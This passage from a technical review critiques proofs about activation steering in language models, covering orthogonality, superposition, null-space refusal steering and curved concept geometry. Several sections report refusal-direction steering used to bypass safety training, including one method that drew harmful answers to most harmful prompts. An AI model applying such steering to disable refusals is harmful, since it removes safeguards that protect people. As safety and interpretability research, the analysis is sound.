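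Careless data don't obviously explain this. Ogasawara and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts with five replies each, from very cold to very warm, and tried to keep the content and degree of agreement the same across the five. In 503 cases the reply was supposed to contradict the user, and a model that reviewed the replies without seeing their warmth labels found none that endorsed the user's mistaken belief. They controlled length less successfully. The warmest reply was longer than the coldest for 79.5% of prompts, so the "warmth" vector may partly encode length.

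Ogasawara and colleagues concede that some entanglement remains. They explain in an appendix that the change of coordinates removes only the linear overlap between two vectors, and that activations for high sycophancy and low warmth stay close together afterwards. The first point is sound, but the second is puzzling. If high sycophancy lay close to low warmth, we would expect lowering sycophancy to raise warmth, but warmth fell. They also observe that hardly any training examples are in the region that is warm and not sycophantic. Their theorem implies that an activation exists for every combination of coordinates, including that one. But a model in which such activations have rarely occurred may not respond to them with a warm and candid reply.

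The additive version raises a separate problem. Suppose one adds α to coordinate j and leaves the rest alone. Then

x′ = r + U(z + αe_j) = x + αu_j,

which is plain vector addition. The same holds for several traits at once. With the same vectors and the same step sizes, the two additive rows of the table should therefore be identical, yet warmth is 30.0 in one and 42.0 in the other. Something else must differ, perhaps the vectors or the step that a setting of 1 stands for, but the paper does not identify it. Until someone does, a reviewer should not credit those 12 points to the theorem.

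The experiments support the third property, order independence, much better. When Ogasawara and colleagues set each trait to a target without separating the coordinates, the second step partly undid the first. They measured how much the power-seeking score varied as they changed the coordination setting. The average standard deviation was 1.492 when they steered power first and 0.137 when they steered it second. With separate coordinates, the order made almost no difference (1.112 and 1.111). This part of the theorem applies to behaviour because it concerns the whole activation. If two procedures produce the same activation, every later layer computes the same output from it, but holding one coordinate fixed does not guarantee this.

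Order independence did not reduce interference overall. Across the ten comparisons between strongly correlated traits, the average standard deviation with separate coordinates was 0.827 in either order. Without separate coordinates, it was 0.975 for the trait steered first and 0.355 for the trait steered second, an average of 0.665. Setting a target instead of adding a vector seems to account for much of the improvement over plain addition, which scored 1.508. Some interference remained even between wealth-seeking and myopia (a preference for immediate reward), whose vectors are almost orthogonal, with a cosine of 0.028. For wealth-seeking, plain addition gave 0.571, setting a target gave 0.227, and also separating the coordinates gave 0.223.

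The benefit also depends on the model, although the theorem holds equally for Llama 2 and Qwen 3. Ogasawara and colleagues measured how far they could move one trait while holding a second at its positive setting. On Llama 2, the average range for correlated pairs was 3.511 with separate coordinates and 1.794 with plain addition. On Qwen 3, for a smaller set of pairs, it was 0.382 with separate coordinates and 0.616 with plain addition.

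### An edit that vanishes on benign prompts

A stronger way to protect other behaviour is to make the whole edit disappear when it is not wanted. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, apply this idea to refusal. Adding a refusal vector r to every activation stops jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), but it also makes the model refuse harmless questions. They replace the fixed vector with one that depends on the activation:

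h′ = h + λΔh,

where λ is the strength and Δ is a matrix. The aim is for Δh to be close to zero on benign prompts and close to r on malicious ones.

To get the first half, collect the activations of many benign prompts as the columns of a matrix H and require ΔH = 0. Every row of Δ must then be orthogonal to every column of H. The vectors with this property form what Sheng and colleagues call the null space of H. They find it from the smaller matrix HHᵀ, which has the same null space. If xᵀHHᵀ = 0, then

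‖Hᵀx‖² = xᵀHHᵀx = 0,

so x is orthogonal to every column of H, and the converse is immediate. The eigenvectors of HHᵀ with eigenvalue zero therefore span the null space. With these eigenvectors as the columns of Û, the matrix P = ÛÛᵀ projects onto the null space, and PH = 0. Now write Δ = Δ̃P. Whatever Δ̃ is,

ΔH = Δ̃PH = 0.

That leaves Δ̃ free, so Sheng and colleagues fit it by regularised least squares to make Δ̃P map the activations of 2,000 malicious prompts as close to r as possible.

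This guarantee is much stronger than a guarantee that a coordinate stays fixed, because a zero edit leaves the whole activation unchanged, along with everything the model computes from it. But the proof covers only the sampled activations (the columns of H) and their weighted sums. The conclusion in the appendix is broader, that the method yields "a zero steering term for every benign activation". The columns come from the last token of each prompt, so if the edit stays on while the model writes its answer, it also applies to activations outside the sample.

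In two dimensions, if the sampled activations are (1, 0) and (2, 0), the null space is the line along (0, 1). A new benign prompt with activation (1, 0.5) has a component of 0.5 along that line, so the edit will usually affect it. If the second sampled activation were (2, 0.1), the sample would span the whole plane. Only the zero vector would then be orthogonal to both points, so P would be zero and the method would do nothing.

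Activations in the Llama model have 4,096 dimensions, and Sheng and colleagues used about 14,000 benign prompts. Once 4,096 of the sampled activations are linearly independent, there is no exact null space left to use. Sheng and colleagues therefore treat the smallest eigenvalues as zero. They set p = 0.6, so this applies to the 60% of directions with the smallest eigenvalues, or about 2,458 of the 4,096.

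After this approximation, PH is no longer zero. The squared lengths of its columns add up to the sum of the eigenvalues that were rounded down, so the squared lengths of the edits on the sample add up to at most

λ²‖Δ̃‖² × (sum of the rounded-down eigenvalues),

where ‖Δ̃‖ is the most that Δ̃ can stretch a vector. Sheng and colleagues do not state this bound, but it describes the method they ran, and anyone with the fitted matrices could compute it. They do show that the eigenvalues fall steeply towards zero, which is a reason to hope that the bound is small.

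Evidence about prompts outside the sample has to come from experiments, and that evidence is good. XSTest contains 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, and its score is the percentage the model answers. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, of which Sheng and colleagues used 100. The third figure in each cell comes from adding r to every activation.

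| Model | XSTest: unsteered / AlphaSteer / r everywhere | GSM8K: unsteered / AlphaSteer / r everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.4 / 91.2 / 4.0 | 81 / 84 / 65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.2 / 95.6 / 71.6 | 96 / 95 / 1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.0 / 79.2 / 6.0 | 79 / 79 / 0 |

On XSTest, the losses were three questions for Llama, four for Qwen and seven for Gemma. The average share of jailbreak attempts that the models refused rose to more than 90%, from about half for Llama and a quarter or less for Qwen and Gemma. CAST, a rival method that switches steering on when an activation crosses a similarity threshold, misclassified mathematics problems as harmful requests and scored zero on GSM8K with all three models.

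The small changes in score also show that the edit was not exactly zero. Sheng and colleagues always chose the most probable next token, so a zero edit would have reproduced the unsteered answers, apart from numerical noise. In the main text, they claim only that benign activations stay "nearly unaffected", which fits these results better than their claim in the appendix.

They also tested whether the protection extends to a kind of prompt absent from the benign sample. When they removed all mathematics from the sample, GSM8K accuracy stayed at 84 for Llama but fell from 95 to 91 for Qwen and from 79 to 78 for Gemma. To explain this, they measured coverage, the share of a test activation's squared length that lies within the leading 40% of directions in the benign sample. Removing mathematics lowered average coverage for mathematics prompts only from 0.97 to 0.92. In general, coverage ranged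 from 0.959 to 0.993 across Llama's layers. The uncovered part, up to 4.1% of the squared length or 20% of the length, is roughly what P lets through to Δ̃.

In an experiment with smaller samples, using only 1,000 benign prompts left at least 3,096 directions exactly orthogonal to the whole sample. At the usual setting the method keeps about 2,458 directions, so all of them can be exactly orthogonal and the theorem holds without approximation. Yet XSTest compliance was only 48%, compared with 58% for 3,000 prompts and 91.2% for 14,000. GSM8K accuracy was 46%, 78% and 84% respectively. Results on new prompts were worst in the run where the guarantee was exactly true, because a small sample leaves out many of the directions that ordinary prompts use.

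Choosing p also involves a trade-off. On Llama, raising it from 0.6 to 0.99 increased the share of refused attacks from about 92% to 99%, but the XSTest score fell from 91.2% to 78.0% and the GSM8K score from 84 to 33. Users have to choose p by measurement because the theorem doesn't show which value is best.

A property that is true by construction can still be a good design specification. An engineer who wants harmless prompts left alone is right to build that requirement into the method, and comparison with the unconstrained vector r suggests that the null-space constraint helped enormously. The authors deserve credit for choosing the constraint well and for benchmarks showing that it generalises, but the proof that PH = 0 adds little to either.

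### A rotation confined to a plane

Vu and Nguyen protect other behaviour by limiting where the edit can act. Their rotation turns p, the part of an activation in the plane of the unit vectors v and w, into a vector p′ of the same length and leaves the remainder h − p alone. For any other direction f, the change in the dot product is

f·h′ − f·h = f·(p′ − p).

If f is orthogonal to both v and w, the change is zero. If the projection of f onto the plane has length s, the change is at most 2s‖p‖. A random unit vector in thousands of dimensions has a very small projection onto any given plane, so steering hardly affects a random f.

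However, the features a model uses are not random with respect to this plane. Vu and Nguyen write that the plane should "ideally" be perpendicular to other features, and their claim that the rotation minimises interference depends on this condition. They support it with the hypothesis that features are nearly orthogonal to one another. Even if that is right, it applies only to v, and only if v is a clean feature direction. To get the second vector, w, they compute a refusal vector at each of many points in the network, take the first principal component of these vectors, and remove the part along v. The result describes how the refusal vector varies with depth, and it could easily contain parts of other features. They acknowledge that their choice of plane is heuristic.

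Vu and Nguyen's experiments support selectivity in most of the models they tried. They steered six models to angles at 10-degree intervals around the circle, using an adaptive version that rotates an activation only if it has a positive component along v. Accuracy on a set of general benchmarks mostly stayed close to the unsteered level, but the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy dropped on every benchmark between 160 and 280 degrees. Vu and Nguyen attribute this drop to several features competing within the plane, which would violate the condition they called ideal. They also tried a random plane, which had little or no effect on refusal in five of the six models. The algebra is the same for that plane, so the method's success depends on which plane is chosen.

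The word "minimises" invites a further question, namely what the alternatives are. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, make the comparison precise. They scale activations to length 1 and fix the cosine that the steered activation x must have with the target direction. Collateral damage is then the expected squared change along the other feature directions f:

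E[(f·(x − h))²] = (x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h), with Σ = E[ffᵀ].

If the other features spread evenly in all directions, Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix and the best x is the one nearest to h. That point lies in the plane through h and the target direction. This plane changes from one activation to the next, so the point generally doesn't lie in the fixed plane that Vu and Nguyen use.

For example, let v = (1, 0, 0), w = (0, 1, 0) and h = (0.6, 0, 0.8), and suppose the aim is to remove the component along v. Rotation in the fixed plane gives (0, 0.6, 0.8), at a squared distance of 0.72 from h. The nearest unit vector with no component along v is (0, 0, 1), at a squared distance of 0.40. Rotation in the fixed plane also cannot raise the cosine with v above 0.6, which limits how strongly one can steer. So the method does not minimise interference even when features are evenly spread, a condition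 that would seem to favour it.

Vu and Nguyen's experiments seem to suggest the opposite. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, they compared steering in their fixed plane with steering in the plane through h and v. They measured perplexity, or how surprising a text is to the unsteered model, which tends to rise when the output turns to gibberish. The highest perplexity at any angle was 2.7 for the fixed plane and 33.5 for the other. But the same angle produces very different edits in the two planes. Turning h to zero degrees in its plane with v makes the whole activation a multiple of v and erases everything else, while steering in the fixed plane changes only p. The comparison shows that confining the edit is a good safeguard against excessive steering, but it doesn't establish which method does less damage for the same effect on the target.

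Matching the steering effect matters when comparing methods, because a weak edit can easily leave other behaviour unchanged. In Gemma-2-9B, Nguyen and colleagues found that Angular Steering preserved benchmark performance but steered successfully less than 10% of the time. Plain addition succeeded 30 to 40% of the time but reduced performance by 10 to 20%. Vu and Nguyen also saw the weakest effect on Gemma.

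Nguyen and colleagues estimate Σ from activations, as the average of hhᵀ over ordinary text, rather than assuming that features spread evenly, because nobody has a full list of a model's features. They then search for the x that minimises the resulting damage. Their proof that the search reaches the minimum is another result about a chosen objective, but they also checked the objective against behaviour. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the correlation between average collateral damage and accuracy was below −0.9 on each of six benchmarks. Some of that correlation may arise because stronger steering both increases the damage and lowers accuracy. Even so, it connects geometry to behaviour, which a proof that steering leaves the complement of a plane fixed does not do.

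### Whether the rotation preserves length

Vu and Nguyen also promise that rotation does not change the length of an activation. In *Selective Steering*, Dang and Ngo (2026) state in Proposition 1 that the formula Vu and Nguyen use in practice does not preserve length in general. They argue that the change in length pushes activations outside their normal range and makes small models produce incoherent text.

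The proposition is wrong about the formula as printed. The remainder h − p is orthogonal to the plane, and p′ has the same length as p, so by Pythagoras

‖h′‖² = ‖h − p‖² + ‖p′‖² = ‖h − p‖² + ‖p‖² = ‖h‖².

If h = (3, 4, 12) and the first two axes span the plane, the formula gives (5, 0, 12) at θ = 0. Both vectors have length 13. Dang and Ngo describe θ = 0 as the identity transformation, which would be true if θ were the amount of rotation. The mistake seems to come from confusing that angle with the one in the formula, which is the angle at which every activation ends up. Setting θ = 0 can therefore move an activation a long way without changing its length.

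Dang and Ngo's method still did better than Angular Steering in their experiments. Angular Steering often produced perplexity above their threshold of 2.0, especially in models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, while their method never did in the eight models they tested. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, their method got harmful answers to 74% of harmful prompts, against 13% for Angular Steering and 39% for its adaptive version. Both methods preserve the length of activations, so length cannot explain the difference, but either of two other changes might. Dang and Ngo steer only at layers where the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts fall on opposite sides along v, and they rotate every activation by the same amount instead of to the same angle. Rotating by a fixed amount can be reversed, but rotating to a fixed angle cannot, because it can send both (3, 4, 12)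 and (5, 0, 12) to (5, 0, 12), which removes the difference between them before later layers can use it.

It is also unclear how much an activation's length matters in these models. The rescaling before each layer's computation removes most differences in length, as Vu and Nguyen point out, but length can still matter in the residual stream, where a longer activation turns less when a later layer adds its output. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) describes a suitable test, which compares two steering methods that give an activation the same direction but different lengths.

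## Checking the orthogonality assumption against superposition

An m-dimensional space can contain at most m mutually orthogonal directions. If a model represents more than m features, as in superposition, the orthogonality assumption is false for at least some of them. How much this matters depends on how large the overlaps are and whether later layers are affected by them.

### More features than dimensions

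An m-dimensional space can contain at most m nonzero, mutually orthogonal vectors. Suppose w₁, …, w_k are such vectors and a₁w₁ + … + a_k w_k = 0. Taking the dot product with w₁ gives a₁‖w₁‖² = 0, so a₁ = 0, and the same argument applies to every other coefficient. The vectors are therefore linearly independent, and since m dimensions allow at most m linearly independent vectors, k ≤ m.

Superposition can work because most features are absent from most text. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example. Two features, each 0 or 1, share one number, h = f₁ − f₂. A readout takes the positive part of h as the first feature and the positive part of −h as the second. This is correct unless both features are present. If each feature independently occurs 1% of the time, the readout fails on one input in 10,000. The best linear readout does much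 worse. It leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are.

One steering vector can satisfy the orthogonality assumption even under superposition. A model could reserve a dimension for an important feature and represent all the others in the remaining m − 1. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) notes that important features may benefit from smaller overlaps. But not every feature can be orthogonal to all the others, so a proof that assumes orthogonality for all concepts at once conflicts with superposition. If a paper assumes it only between one vector and a list of named concepts, measuring the cosines will test the assumption.

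### The Welch bound in Gemma 2 2B

The Welch bound is a lower limit on how much n directions must overlap in m dimensions. Let the directions have length 1 and be the columns of a matrix W. The entries of WᵀW are then the cosines between them, with ones on the diagonal. The eigenvalues of WᵀW add up to n, and at most m of them are nonzero, so their squares add up to at least n²/m. The squares of the eigenvalues have the same total as the squares of the entries, and the diagonal accounts for n of it. The squared cosines between different directions therefore add up to at least

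n²/m − n = n(n − m)/m.

Dividing by the n(n − 1) ordered pairs gives a limit on the coherence μ, the average squared cosine between different feature directions:

μ ≥ (n − m) / (m(n − 1)).

Three directions at 120 degrees in a plane meet this limit exactly, since each cosine is −1/2 and the bound is 1/4.

For a realistic case, take Gemma 2 2B, a small language model whose activations have 2,304 dimensions. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, study it with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Their dictionary has 65,536 features, of which 20 are active at a time. The bound gives:

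- a coherence of at least 63,232 / (2,304 × 65,535) ≈ 0.00042, which makes the root-mean-square cosine at least about 0.020, or an angle of about 89 degrees;
- an average of at least 63,232 / 2,304 ≈ 27.4 for the sum of one feature's squared cosines with all the others;
- a sum of only about 19 × 0.00042 ≈ 0.008 for one active feature and the other 19, if the overlaps are at the minimum and the active features are a random selection.

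Random directions come very close to this minimum. Their expected squared cosine is 1/m, so in 2,304 dimensions the root-mean-square cosine is 1/48, or about 0.021. Features in a space this large are nearly orthogonal even without training.

Changing the readout does not remove the limit. The separate coordinates of Ogasawara and colleagues require linearly independent steering vectors, so they can cover at most m features. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) proves that the same minimum applies to every set of linear readouts in which each readout gives 1 for its own feature.

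### When a small overlap matters

At the minimum overlap, adding αv shifts a typical readout of another feature by 0.02α. If a later layer reads a few features and ignores small values, a shift this small may have no effect. Even the root-sum-square of the shifts in all 19 other active features is only about 0.09α.

Combined in the same way, the shifts in all 65,535 other features come to √27.4 α ≈ 5.2α, about five times the intended change. A later layer with random weights on these features would respond weakly, but one whose weights matched the pattern of overlaps would respond strongly. The same departure from orthogonality can therefore be harmless or serious, depending on how later layers weight the features.

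An average also hides how much individual pairs overlap. The power-seeking and coordination vectors, for example, have a cosine of 0.87. A pair like that would add 0.76 to a feature's sum of squared cosines, less than 3% of 27.4, yet steering one trait would shift the readout of the other by 0.87α. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) points out that the Welch bound does not determine which pair overlaps or how much damage that pair does.

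The damage also depends on which features are already active. For the three directions at 120 degrees, suppose the model reads each feature with a dot product and sets negative results to zero. Shi and colleagues show that this recovers a single active feature exactly, because its effect on the other two readouts is negative. Now suppose the second feature has the value 1 and an engineer adds 2 to the first. The readout of the second becomes 1 − 2 × ½ = 0, so steering has erased it. Models can tolerate superposition partly because features rarely occur together, but steering can activate a feature alongside others it rarely occurs with.

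### A bound based on coherence

Miller and colleagues replace the orthogonality assumption with a measurable quantity. In their theoretical model, an activation is X = DZ, where Z lists the feature values and the columns of D are feature directions of length 1. Ideally, the output would depend on AZ for some matrix A. The model instead takes the dot product of X with each feature direction, which gives DᵀX = DᵀDZ, so its output depends on ADᵀDZ. AZ and ADᵀDZ are equal for every A and Z only if DᵀD is the identity matrix, which requires all the feature directions to be orthogonal.

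They then add δ to one feature and compare the ideal output probabilities with the model's. Suppose K features are active, chosen at random, with independent values of mean zero and variance σ². Averaged over the choice of steered feature, the expected squared distance between the two sets of probabilities is at most

½‖A‖²(n − 1)μ(Kσ² + δ²),

where ‖A‖ is the most that A can stretch a vector. If μ = 0, the mismatch vanishes, as it would under the orthogonality assumption. If μ is small but not zero, the theorem still applies, unlike a proof that needs exact right angles.

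The factor (n − 1)μ makes the bound loose. It is the same sum of squared cosines as before, and it is at least 27.4 for the Gemma dictionary. The squared distance between two sets of probabilities cannot exceed 2, so the bound is informative only if ‖A‖δ is below about 0.38, even if we ignore the term with σ. With an ordinary softmax, an edit that weak can change the odds between two tokens by a factor of at most 1.7. Miller and colleagues also found the bound loose in a small simulation with 12 features in 8 dimensions, although the actual mismatch fell as coherence fell.

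Several of the theorem's own assumptions remain idealised:

- The activation is exactly a sum of dictionary features, with nothing left over.
- The model reads every feature with a dot product along the feature's own direction.
- One linear map and a softmax connect these readouts to the output, although Miller and colleagues insert the autoencoder after layer 13 of 26.
- In the version with K active features, the features occur at random and their values average zero. Real features often occur together, and the autoencoder keeps the largest values, which are nearly always positive, so interference can accumulate instead of cancelling.

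### Penalising overlap

To test whether lower coherence helps in practice, Miller and colleagues trained the autoencoder with a penalty of λ times the sum of squared dot products between features. To save computation, they applied the penalty to 1,024 randomly chosen features at each step. They then froze the dictionary, placed the autoencoder inside Gemma so that all information had to pass through it, and fine-tuned the rest of the model on mathematics problems. The experiment therefore tests a model adapted to a more orthogonal dictionary and doesn't show orthogonality in an existing model.

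They identified 12 features for male first names and took 30 word problems about men. For every ordered pair of names, they switched off the feature for the name in the problem and inserted the other name's feature with a value of 200, which gave 12 × 11 × 30 = 3,960 examples. The new name appeared in 62.2% of answers without the penalty and 74.9% with the strongest penalty, λ = 10⁻⁴. Accuracy on the problems did not change significantly.

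The improvement from 62.2% to 74.9% is good evidence that the penalty made the intended edit more reliable. It is weaker evidence about interference, because it measures the target behaviour. Two other measurements address interference more directly: the share of the original answer's tokens that reappear in the same order after the swap (higher is better), and how far the distribution of active features changes (lower is better).

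| Penalty λ | Original answer retained | Change in features used |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.773 | 0.214 |

The strongest penalty did slightly better than none, but the two weaker ones did worse on both measures, even though they also reduced overlap. Lower coherence therefore did not reliably mean less interference. The strongest penalty also left only about two thirds as many features in use, which might itself make edits cleaner. Other concepts gave more encouraging results. When Miller and colleagues swapped animals, accuracy on the problems was 72.5% with the strongest penalty and 62.8% without it. In a smaller Llama model, the correct name again appeared more often as the penalty rose.

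The features overlapped most without a penalty, and Miller and colleagues conclude that features tend towards orthogonality only when training pushes them to. Their comparison lacks a random baseline, but Borobia and colleagues provide one for other dictionaries. They examined 40 released matrices, 24 of them from sparse autoencoders, and computed the least interference that any linear readout could achieve. This interference was 0.6% to 20% above the theoretical minimum, while random directions came within 0.05% of it.

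A sparse autoencoder can split one feature into several similar ones, so some of this overlap might come from the method. However, when Borobia and colleagues trained autoencoders in the same way on a randomly initialised model, the overlap was within 0.7% of the minimum. The extra overlap therefore seems to reflect what the trained model learned.

### The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, accept that concepts overlap and try to explain why steering works on some prompts and fails on others. They begin with a counterexample to orthogonality that uses three concepts, each of which flips the sign of one coordinate (x, y or z) in a three-dimensional space. Each concept can change while the others stay fixed, so they are causally separable in the sense of Park and colleagues. But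 if a model represents them in two dimensions, they cannot all be orthogonal to one another.

Nonzero orthogonal vectors are linearly independent under any inner product, so a causal inner product cannot exist once there are more mutually separable concepts than dimensions. This is consistent with the experiment by Park and colleagues, which used 27 concepts and thousands of dimensions.

The new hypothesis drops orthogonality but keeps the assumption that every concept has a fixed linear direction. It also assumes an idealised "output representation space" in which each point corresponds to a particular output, so an edited activation determines the resulting text. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their hypothesis is a conceptual framework that nobody can verify directly.

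For a given prompt, let d be the difference between the representation of a fluent answer that expresses the target concept and that of the original answer. Gao and colleagues call the direction of d the central axis and write d = v₁ + … + v_n, with one contribution from each concept. They split each vᵢ into a part along d and a part rᵢ orthogonal to it, and find that

r₁ + … + r_n = 0.

They interpret this as a balance between the target concept and the others that keeps the output coherent.

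The parts orthogonal to d must balance because the vectors add up to d, which has no part orthogonal to itself. For example, if d = (2, 0) = (1, 3) + (4, −1) + (−3, −2), the second coordinates add up to zero, as they must for any vectors with that sum. An incoherent answer would have the same balance, so the balance cannot explain coherence.

Another of their theorems is wrong as they describe it. They write that increasing the length of a steering vector's part orthogonal to the axis "necessarily increases" the hidden contribution of concepts in the orthogonal space. Suppose the axis is (1, 0, 0) and the only hidden concept direction is (0, 1, 0). Changing the steering vector from (1, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 5) increases the length of its orthogonal part from 1 to about 5.1, but its component along the concept direction stays at 1.

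A third result does depend on superposition. With more concepts than dimensions, different mixtures of concepts can produce the same d, so the mixture can't be identified from d. The model could therefore respond differently to the same steering vector on two prompts with the same d.

Gao and colleagues tested the hypothesis on 100 concepts in two models, Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA2-7B-Chat. A language model judged whether each output expressed the concept or had become nonsense.

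One test gradually removed the part of the steering vector orthogonal to each prompt's axis. The concept then needed a higher steering strength to appear, and the output stayed coherent for longer. The hypothesis predicts both trends, but removing part of the vector also shortens it, and a shorter vector might well produce both trends simply by having a weaker effect overall.

In another, they fitted steerability to a formula in the angle between the steering vector and the axis. The correlation had a single peak, as predicted, although the formula's exponents were free to vary.

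Prompts with similar difference vectors did not tend to show the concept at similar steering strengths (a correlation of −0.034). This fits the claim that d does not determine the response, but noise or nonlinear effects in later layers could also produce a correlation near zero. The experiments give good reason to doubt that one vector works equally well on every prompt, but they are weaker evidence for a cylindrical geometry.

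### Deriving orthogonality from training

The best theoretical case for orthogonality comes from *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, which derives it from a model of training instead of assuming it. In this model, each word stands for a combination of yes-or-no concepts, such as royal and female. A context settles some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but not gender. Training fits a vector f to each context and a vector g to each word, and the softmax of the dot products f·g gives the word probabilities.

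The orthogonality result has these conditions:

- every combination of concepts has its own word and a positive probability;
- training covers every combination and every possible context;
- no chain of dependencies connects the two concepts;
- the learned probabilities are exactly right in the relevant contexts;
- each concept has the same direction among the context vectors as among the word vectors.

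The log-odds of "king" against "queen" are f·(g_king − g_queen), where f is the context vector and g_king and g_queen are the word vectors. Learning that the person is royal doesn't change these odds, so the resulting change in f must be orthogonal to g_king − g_queen. If the context vectors and word vectors share a direction for royalty, that direction is orthogonal to the one for gender.

Deleting the premises one at a time shows that the argument does not require the two concepts to be independent. Suppose that "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" have probabilities 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, so royalty and gender are strongly related. The odds of "king" against "queen" are still four to one whether or not the context has established that the word is royal, because both words are royal. This fits the paper's simulations, in which concepts became nearly orthogonal regardless of their dependencies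 when there were enough dimensions.

The result depends more on the shared-direction condition. The paper proves that gradient descent produces a shared direction, but only for a simplified part of the training problem that involves one concept and starts from mutually orthogonal vectors. In LLaMA-2, context and word directions for the same concept were only partly aligned. The paper acknowledges that this condition and the one-word-per-combination condition may fail in real models. Superposition requires at least one of the theorem's conditions to fail, since otherwise the theorem would give more than m mutually orthogonal directions in an m-dimensional space, which is impossible.

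This result is conditional but still substantive, and it gives a reason to expect approximate orthogonality among a limited number of concepts near the output. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) makes a related argument for image models, deriving orthogonality across concepts as a necessary condition for recognising new combinations of familiar parts. The tested models had partial, nearly orthogonal structure, and those with more of it generalised better.

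### Near-orthogonality by default

Papers that report nearly orthogonal concepts need to specify which inner product they use. For example, v = (1, 1) and w = (4, −1) are orthogonal under the inner product ⟨x, y⟩ = x₁y₁ + 4x₂y₂, but their ordinary cosine similarity is 0.51, and adding αv to an activation changes the readout along w by 3α. Adding α(1, 4) instead, which is αv multiplied by the matrix of the inner product, leaves that readout unchanged. Orthogonality under a causal inner product therefore leaves a readout unchanged only if the engineer steers with the transformed vector.

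The causal inner product that Park and colleagues use in practice is equivalent to whitening, which rescales the word vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* points out that in a model with at least as many dimensions as words, whitening would make the word vectors orthogonal, or very nearly so, whatever they meant. Real models have far fewer dimensions than words, but random directions in the 2,048 dimensions of the Gemma model that this critique examines are already nearly orthogonal, with a typical cosine of about 0.022.

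Besides the random categories and untrained matrices, the critique tested words for emotions. Words for joy were nearly orthogonal to words for sadness, although one would expect opposites to have a clearly negative cosine. The paper being critiqued, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024), did compare cosines between concepts with cosines between shuffled vectors. This is the right kind of control, because near-orthogonality that remains after shuffling cannot come from the hierarchy of concepts.

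Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, also tested whitening by using it to help transfer concept vectors between languages, in 17 models and four language pairs. Whitening beat a simpler method in 50.3% of comparisons, and in 51.0% when they kept the amounts of rescaling but applied them along random directions. The directions of the causal inner product thus added nothing measurable, but neither version helped much, so this is weak evidence about orthogonality itself.

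The results for ordinary angles need the same baseline. Unrelated concepts in LLaMA-2 are nearly orthogonal, which is consistent with the theory of training, but random directions would be too. Large cosines are more informative, because random directions rarely have them in thousands of dimensions. If a paper claims that its method protects certain concepts, the relevant evidence is the cosine between its steering vector and each of those concepts at the layer where it steers, compared with the cosines for random directions.

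## Checking the linearity assumption

A steering vector can be exactly orthogonal to another concept's direction and still change behaviour that depends on that concept. Orthogonality prevents this only if the model is also linear in the relevant sense. Steering proofs usually make three linearity assumptions: that a concept is a straight direction, that later layers keep separate directions separate, and that the output changes in proportion to the edit.

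### Concepts that curve

The day of the week is the best-known concept without a single direction. In 2024, Engels and colleagues found that language models represent the seven days in a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. No steering vector v can move every day on this circle to the next, because adding v seven times would lead from Monday back to Monday, which requires 7v = 0 and therefore v = 0.

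A straight line between two days also leaves the circle. If the days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre. Its distances to the seven days range from 0.81 to 1.22, so it doesn't clearly represent any of them.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested what a model does at such points. They asked Llama 3.1 8B which day of the week comes a given number of days after another, averaged the activations for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. Then they moved the model's activation from one day to another, either along the curve or along a straight line. Probability passed through the days in order along the curve, but jumped between days that are not neighbours along the straight line.

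They repeated the experiment with months, letters and ages. The first measure in the table is how far the outputs along each route were from outputs the model produces without steering (lower is better). The second is how well distances between activations matched distances between the corresponding outputs.

| Concept | Distance from natural outputs: curve / straight line | Correlation with output distances: curve / straight line |
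|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 / 0.93 | 0.99 / 0.89 |
| Months | 0.36 / 1.09 | 0.89 / 0.53 |
| Letters | 2.42 / 6.95 | 0.999 / 0.71 |
| Ages | 5.21 / 13.49 | 0.999 / 0.36 |

The curve might have worked because of how they fitted it, so they also worked backwards, choosing a natural sequence of outputs and searching for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, these activations followed the fitted curve much better than a straight line did (R² of 0.77 against 0.42).

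Both routes have the same endpoints, so the experiment mainly counts against the idea that half the steering edit produces half the effect. It counts less against guarantees about unrelated concepts, because a circle fits in a plane and the decomposition argument works for a plane as well as for a line.

It is also unclear how many concepts curve in this way. Weekdays and letters have a known order and one-word answers, and Wurgaft and colleagues leave traits such as refusal and sycophancy to future work. *Curveball Steering* (2026) steers along curved paths and reports that this helps most where the activations curve most. A proof that assumes a straight direction may therefore be adequate for some traits but not others.

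A model can also represent a concept in a form that a steering vector cannot use. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) examined five families of factual concepts in Gemma 2 2B. At layer 15, a small neural network could identify all five from the activations, but a score for how well the concepts aligned with the model's output was zero, and steering had no effect. Steering worked at layer 22, where the score was positive. Turner and colleagues, however, steered topics and sentiment most successfully in middle layers, so the best layer probably depends on the kind of concept.

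### Direction and length

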